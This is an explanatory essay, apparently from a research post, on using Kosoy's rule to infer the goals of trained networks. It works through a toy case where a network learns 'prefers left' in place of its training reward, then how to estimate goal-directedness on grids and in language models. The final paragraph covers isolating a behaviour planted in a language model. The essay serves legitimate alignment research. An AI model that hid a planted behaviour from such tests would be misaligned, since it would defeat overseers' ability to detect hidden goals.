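Nobody in these studies applied Kosoy's rule to a trained network. A tester could start with the coloured options, training a small network to pick red out of four with red always on the far left. The rule would then give "prefers red" and "prefers left" equal probability, however many choices she recorded. Next, she could move the colours so that red is never on the far left and record eight more choices. If the network picks the far left every time, only one policy in 65,536 does as well by "prefers left", while any policy does at least as well by "prefers red", because the network never picked red. If each preference takes 3 bits to describe, the rule gives "prefers left" a probability of 99.98%. This contradicts the training reward, but the rule seems to be right.

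The only evidence that the inferred goal is right is the behaviour that the rule has already used. A researcher could infer the goal from half of the altered choices and check it on the other half, but that would test only whether the goal predicts the held-out choices, not whether the goal is right.

The result is less clear if red was occasionally elsewhere during training. The network might then pick red in four of the eight altered choices and the far left in the other four. "Prefers red" and "prefers left" get 30% each, and the exact table gets most of the rest. If the tester adds the hypothesis "likes red and the far left equally", at 5 bits, that hypothesis gets 68%. It may fairly describe a network with two goals, or one that never settled on a goal. A forum post, *Can we learn much by studying the behaviour of RL policies?*, suggests checking whether a trained policy's choices obey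 the axioms of expected utility theory. It would be sensible to do this before applying the rule, because no utility function fits exactly if the choices violate the axioms. The post adds that passing such a check wouldn't show that the network is maximising anything internally.

A better experiment would use the rule to match several networks to their training rewards, rather than to identify one network's exact goal. The tester could train ten networks on ten different rewards, varying the layout during training so that few other rewards would lead to the same behaviour. Guessing would match one network correctly on average. The tester need only assume that each network learned its own reward better than the other nine, even if imperfectly. An untrained network would be a useful control, since the rule should classify it as indifferent.

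Once she moved from coloured options to a grid, there would be too many policies to try them all. She could instead estimate g in stages, by finding what share of random policies get some way towards the agent's score, then what share of variations on those get further, and so on. If policies have a 1 in 32 chance of passing each of six stages, the stages together give 30 bits, and she would need a few thousand runs per stage instead of a billion in total.

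Choosing ξ, the distribution of random policies, is harder. Uniform draws eventually favour the exact table. A natural alternative is to draw random weights for a network of the same design, but many such networks may make the same move everywhere. An agent that always goes right would then look barely competent, because a fair share of random networks would do the same. This might be the correct result for a network that does nothing else. The CoinRun agent would look more competent because it also dodges monsters, which a network with random weights is unlikely to do.

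The researcher also has to choose a language for the utility functions. If she writes them in terms of coins and positions, she limits which goals she can attribute to the network. MacDermott and colleagues hope to define utility functions on a network's hidden states instead, which would allow the functions to use the network's own concepts. But nobody knows how many bits it would take to specify "coin" in terms of hidden states.

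Choosing ξ is even harder for a language model. If the random policies produce random text, any model that writes readable sentences will beat nearly all of them at almost any goal, so most of its g will reflect fluency. For a model with a planted behaviour, the tester could draw the random policies from the same model before the behaviour was planted. That would isolate what the planting added, but any goal the model already had would get no credit, because the random policies would pursue it too.
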